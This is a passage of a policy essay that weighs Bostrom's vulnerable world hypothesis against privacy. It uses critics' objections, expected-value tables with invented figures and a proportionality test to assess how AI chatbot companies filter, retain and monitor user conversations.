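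He leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it doesn't. He thinks the argument gives one reason for surveillance, with a strength roughly proportional to the likelihood of a black ball, and he doesn't say whether that reason outweighs the others. He wants the monitoring to target only acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. He also thinks governments might sensibly start with partial measures, such as tracking key materials, tightening checks on the customers of biotechnology suppliers and vetting laboratory staff.

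Critics often miss these conditions. When Tabarrok's *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* attacked the panopticon, commenters objected that Bostrom analyses it without recommending it. Tabarrok replied that Bostrom's summary for policymakers calls for "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" if civilisation is to have a general defence against such inventions. Bostrom does say that, but he doesn't say the benefits of this defence would outweigh its harms.

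### Whether the danger is coming

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that individuals are becoming more destructive. He had seen no data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poisons, germs or computer attacks. He quotes Anders Sandberg, who had looked for a strong trend in the damage small groups can do and found none. This is good evidence against a steady rise but weak evidence against a sudden discovery, which would not appear in any series until it happened. The evidence also predates chatbots whose developers rate them as able to help novices make known weapons.

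In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects to the urn metaphor because people who draw balls from an urn have no idea what will come out, while engineers usually know a good deal about technologies close to those they already have. He wants researchers to map possible technologies and mark the dangerous regions so that governments can avoid them. Bostrom accepts a modest version of this approach. He would slow dangerous research and speed up protective work such as monitoring disease outbreaks and filtering air. A map would help most with dangers that experts can foresee. It would have helped less with nuclear fission, whose possibilities Ernest Rutherford, a leading physicist, dismissed as "moonshine" shortly before Szilard had his idea.

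Tabarrok argues that cheap vaccines, good masks or a genetically strengthened immune system could defeat an engineered virus without surveillance, and that faster progress would bring them sooner. One commenter pointed out that inventing a vaccine doesn't get people vaccinated. An attacker needs to release a virus only once, in one place, whereas a defence has to reach nearly everyone. Still, Tabarrok could have made more of the advantages protective technology has over surveillance. A stockpile of masks also helps against natural epidemics, and a government can't use it against political opponents.

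### How few people want mass death, and why that may not help

Very few people want to kill millions. Most terrorists have political goals, and a plague that also killed their own supporters would not achieve them. The groups that want destruction for its own sake tend to be small and not very competent. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin failed.

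Bostrom argues that the number of people willing to devastate civilisation matters less than one would think. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to do so with a technology that does not exist yet. If the number needed could be anything from one to a million, with each tenfold range equally likely, the chance that N willing people are enough is log₁₀(N) ÷ 6. That is about 65% for 8,000 people and about 60% for 4,000. Halving the number of willing people therefore removes less than a tenth of the risk, which fits Bostrom's own estimate of 5% to 10%.

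The same formula weakens the use of Bostrom's argument to support ordinary monitoring. A system that stopped 99% of the 8,000 would leave 80, and the risk would still be about 32%. Reading chats would stop far fewer than 99%, because a careful attacker can run an open-weight model at home. Bostrom's reasoning supports nearly perfect monitoring in every country, as he says, but it gives a company very little reason to keep everyone's conversations for another month.

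### Whether watching everyone would work

The people running a near-perfect monitoring system would have to be honest as well as hard to fool. Bostrom acknowledges that a world government would be a single point of failure, because a harmful ideology or interest group that captured it might never give up power. A monitoring system has a similar weakness on a smaller scale. One corrupt official could suppress alerts about a friend, and the FBI's case against Bruce Ivins suggests that dangerous people sometimes work on the inside. A country that trusted its monitors completely might also spend less on vaccines and hospitals.

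Ćirković suspects that surveillance could create some of the people it is meant to catch. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a scientist in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If life under a repressive government drives some people to despair of humanity, creeping surveillance would enlarge the apocalyptic residual. The idea is plausible, but his main illustration is a novel and he offers no figures.

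The most uncomfortable part of Bostrom's case is his claim that governments must build the monitoring system beforehand. He imagines a laboratory publishing a result and a blogger explaining days later how anyone could use it to kill. A government that had waited until then to build the system would be too late. He therefore suggests building the capacity and keeping most of it switched off. He admits that this means "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that a later ruler would only have to turn on, but argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a much worse one built in a panic.

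American experience since 2001 supports both sides of the argument. The NSA's bulk collection of telephone records began in a panic and continued for many years after the panic ended, although reviewers could not find one attack it had stopped.

### Counting expected lives

Many people who don't fully accept any of these premises still think a small chance of an enormous disaster justifies a good deal of monitoring. That thought can be made precise with an expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's size multiplied by its probability.

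As an invented example, suppose that monitoring a billion chatbot users would lower the yearly chance of an attack that kills ten million people from 1% to 0.99%. The chance would fall by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000, so monitoring would save an expected 10,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1,000 lives a year.

That is more lives than many safety regulations save, but it is only one a year for every million people watched. An average American runs about the same risk of dying on the roads in three days. If a government would spend up to $10 million to prevent one death, a little less than American regulators do, the protection is worth $10 a year per person watched. Monitoring would be justified on this basis only if its total cost, including the loss of privacy, were lower than that. Plenty of people would give up the privacy of their chats for $10 a year, but a virologist who expected a police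 visit as a result would not.

Bostrom's tag, at $140, would have to reduce the risk by 14 times as much. With a billion wearers, it would need to cut the yearly chance of an attack by 0.14 percentage points just to cover its running costs. This calculation leaves out any savings on ordinary crime and any value people place on not wearing a camera.

### The risk of lasting repression

So far the sum leaves out what a government might do with the system. Let the added yearly chance of a tyranny be q, and let T be the harm it would do, measured in deaths. Then, ignoring all other costs:

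net lives saved per year = (cut in the chance of an attack × deaths in the attack) − (q × T)

If the tyranny would be exactly as bad as the attack, T is ten million, and the result depends only on whether the chance of tyranny or the chance of attack changes more.

| Cut in yearly chance of attack | Added yearly chance of tyranny | Net expected lives saved per year (invented figures) |
|---|---|---|
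| 1 in 10,000 | none | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | −9,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9,000 |

If monitoring raises the chance of an equally grave tyranny by as much as it lowers the chance of an attack, the whole gain is cancelled. Ten million deaths is a plausible toll for a tyranny, given what Stalin's and Mao's governments did. There is also reason to think that T, the toll of the tyranny, should be larger than the toll of an attack, because survivors of an epidemic can rebuild, while a government that sees every conspiracy forming might stay in power for generations.

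Defenders of monitoring have some decent reasons to argue for a lower q. A successful attack could itself lead to tyranny, since frightened people hand over powers quickly, so preventing attacks also prevents some repression. In a country with strong courts, scanning chats for pathogen recipes may add almost nothing to the risk. Elsewhere it might add a lot, and the same software would work in both places.

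Nobody can check any of these guesses. Detecting a change of one in 10,000 in a yearly risk would take millions of years of records, and no attack of this kind has ever happened. The chance of tyranny is no easier to measure. Secrecy makes checking harder, because a government that monitors people usually hides both what it collects and what it has prevented. Sagar argues in *Who Holds the Balance* that this hampers even checks made after the event. So people who already favour monitoring will tend to choose figures from the top or bottom row of the table, and its opponents from the rows in between.

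Hanson worries about this way of thinking. He suspects that policies built around very unlikely extremes go wrong, much as lawyers say bad cases make bad law, because it is so hard to weigh an extreme scenario that calls for more government against one that calls for less. The calculation is still useful for comparing measures. A filter that blocks an answer without knowing who asked adds practically nothing to q, so it may be worthwhile even if its benefit is small. A central government archive of everyone's questions needs a large and well-supported benefit, because a later government could search it for dissidents.

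### Whose liberty, and whose security

Politicians usually describe the choice as a balance between liberty and security, as though a whole country gave up a little of one to get more of the other. Brookings' *Against a Crude Balance* notes that the image of a balance keeps returning even after people reject it, and is especially vivid in arguments about surveillance. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron criticised it in a 2003 article, when American politicians were calling for a "new balance" after the September 11 attacks. *How Terrorism Upsets Liberty* (Meisels, 2005) sets out his objections.

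Waldron argues mainly that the people who lose liberty are often not the people who gain security. The new American rules on arrests, wiretaps and investigations applied more to foreign residents than to citizens, and he expected further measures to fall mostly on Arabs. That amounts to trading "the liberties of the few against the security of the majority". The $10 figure above hides the same imbalance because it is an average. Most of the billion users would notice no loss, while a few biologists, novelists and Muslim students could lose a job or face a police search.

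The objection can also apply to civil libertarians, who may find it easy to defend freedom because they live away from the danger. Colgate University's *How Does a Country Balance Its National Security With Civil Liberties* (2022) describes a cartoon in which residents of a downtown Chicago neighbourhood plead for stronger police powers while civil libertarians in the suburbs denounce the idea. An engineered epidemic would threaten the suburbs as well, but people in countries with few hospitals would probably suffer most, and they have no say in what American companies monitor.

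Waldron made two further points that apply directly to AI companies. He argued that anyone who wants to restrict a right has to show that the restriction would make people substantially safer, and that wanting to calm the public or be seen doing something is not enough. He also thought people should expect a government to eventually misuse any power it receives for purposes other than the original one. After Tumbler Ridge, a promise to review a year of flagged messages might have met the first requirement, but only if someone could show that the review found dangerous people.

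### Rights as limits on the sum

Some philosophers reject expected-value reasoning here because they treat a right as a limit on what anyone may do to a person, even for the sake of a better total. The disagreement is clearest in Bostrom's discussion of preventive imprisonment. He predicts that after bombs had ruined a few cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, though he does not endorse this. Suppose each plotter would otherwise kill a million people. If only expected lives count, jailing a hundred innocent people per plotter is clearly justified, and so is jailing 100,000. Someone who thinks innocent people have a right not to be imprisoned will see a serious wrong at either number.

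Even these philosophers allow exceptions, mainly to protect other people's rights. The millions who would die in an epidemic have rights too, so on this view security can count as something owed to each person. Waldron's later chapter, *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)* (2009), considers whether people can enjoy any rights without security. Meisels goes further and drops the idea of balance, arguing that people accept government in order to be safe and that personal safety comes before liberty. This is persuasive about bombs and plagues, but people also need to be safe from the police, since an innocent prisoner has lost security as well as freedom.

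Hardly anyone treats privacy as absolute. Waldron treats the ban on torture as absolute, even when torture would reveal the location of a ticking bomb, and he objects to people who use far-fetched examples to weaken a moral rule. Mendus (2012), in *Professor Waldron Goes to Washington*, replies that such absolutism is naive advice for people who have to govern. The "easy nukes" story is a similar example, and much of the panopticon's appeal comes from it. For surveillance, the position of the writer and politician Michael Ignatieff is easier to accept. As Democratiya (2005) summarises it, violating rights is always wrong but sometimes necessary to preserve democracy.

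If Ignatieff is right, an official who searches an innocent person's chats for a good reason still owes that person something, perhaps an explanation, an apology or compensation. The San Francisco father who lost his Google account over a medical photograph got none of these, even after the police cleared him.

### Proportionality, step by step

European courts apply these ideas through a proportionality test. They consider a measure's aim, then its effectiveness, then any gentler alternatives, and finally its balance of good and harm. A measure must pass each step before they consider the next.

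The order of these steps matters because ten million deaths would outweigh almost any loss of privacy if the two were weighed directly. Under the test, the government must first produce evidence that the measure reduces the danger, then explain why a gentler one would not do. A frightening scenario alone meets neither requirement. The last step is still a weighing, so Waldron's complaint about averages applies, and a fair court would look at the people who bear the heaviest burden.

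Stopping a model from explaining how to make or spread a pathogen obviously serves a serious aim. It works fairly well, though determined users get through. It is hard to think of a less intrusive measure, since the filter need not know who is asking. Researchers lose useful answers, but verified access reduces that loss for some of them. Blocking detailed weapons instructions is therefore easily justified. Blocking nearly all of biology, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable, is harder to defend for long, because a general explanation of how a virus multiplies adds so little to the danger. Anthropic seems to have reached the same view, since it has cut those blocks heavily.

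**Keeping everyone's prompts for 30 days.** The aim is the same, and the records let a company link one user's repeated attempts or spot an attack spread over many conversations. They would capture only part of a weapons project that lasted for months. The measure is harder to justify because there are less intrusive alternatives. A first-stage filter can already pick out nearly all conversations about biology, and another can pick out cybersecurity. A company could keep those and delete the rest, including conversations about users' divorces or diagnoses. It would miss some misuse disguised as another subject, but it would need to show that such cases are common before it kept everything. For large businesses, Anthropic has found a less intrusive arrangement, in which the customer holds the records. Keeping conversations on sensitive subjects for 30 days looks proportionate if there are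 few reviewers and a log of what they open, but on the evidence so far, keeping everything for that long does not.

Monitoring everyone in real time has a very serious aim, but there is no evidence that it would work. Monitoring only chatbots fails because dangerous users can go elsewhere. Bostrom's version, which puts cameras around people's necks, might succeed if every country joined, but no government can promise that. It also fails the test of trying gentler measures first, at least for now. The United States, for example, still does not require suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Monitoring everyone could also lead to a permanent tyranny.

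If somebody showed that a person could start a deadly epidemic with household materials, supplier checks would become useless and the case for close monitoring would be much stronger. The EU's Court of Justice already allows a similar temporary exception for genuine threats to national security. Bostrom would say that by then it would be too late to build anything. Governments could partly address this by building protections that monitor nobody, such as vaccine factories, air filters and systems for spotting outbreaks. Legislators could also write emergency monitoring powers in advance, with an expiry date and a named court to supervise them. That would save some of the weeks governments lose to argument, but not the years Bostrom thinks a full panopticon would take to build.

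### Whether people can watch the watchers

In *The Transparent Society* (1998), the physicist and novelist David Brin argued that cameras would spread whatever the law said, and that the important question was who could see the pictures. He imagined two cities with cameras on every lamp post. In one, only the police see the pictures. In the other, any citizen can look through any street camera, and also into the police station. Brin preferred the second city because officials would find it harder to abuse their power if they knew people could see them.

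Brin's proposal is meant to reduce q in the sum above while keeping the monitoring. Bostrom suggests a version in which software could send anonymised footage to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities would receive it only if at least ten of them thought it deserved investigation. He would also require several independent bodies to give permission before the system could run.

Public oversight of the people doing the monitoring works badly for private conversations. A street camera shows what any passer-by could have seen, but a panel of citizens reviewing a flagged chat would be reading a stranger's private words, and each person added to check the reviewers would read them too. Some secrecy is also justified, because a company that published exactly what its detectors look for would help attackers avoid detection. The user also has less power than the officer who opens her file,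 since she cannot search his house in return. She needs a court that will hear her complaint, and someone has to tell her about the search before she can complain.

Some of the openness of Brin's city is still possible. Companies could publish regular figures on the accounts they flag, read and report, and on how often the reports were right. Outside inspectors could test the detectors and read the logs of who opened what, without seeing most of the conversations. Companies could also tell users afterwards that reviewers had investigated and cleared them, unless that would expose a live investigation. These measures wouldn't make the panopticon safe, because a government that had captured the system could also dismiss the inspectors. They would be a much more effective check on the narrower monitoring that AI companies already do, since the courts and newspapers that would enforce them still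 work.
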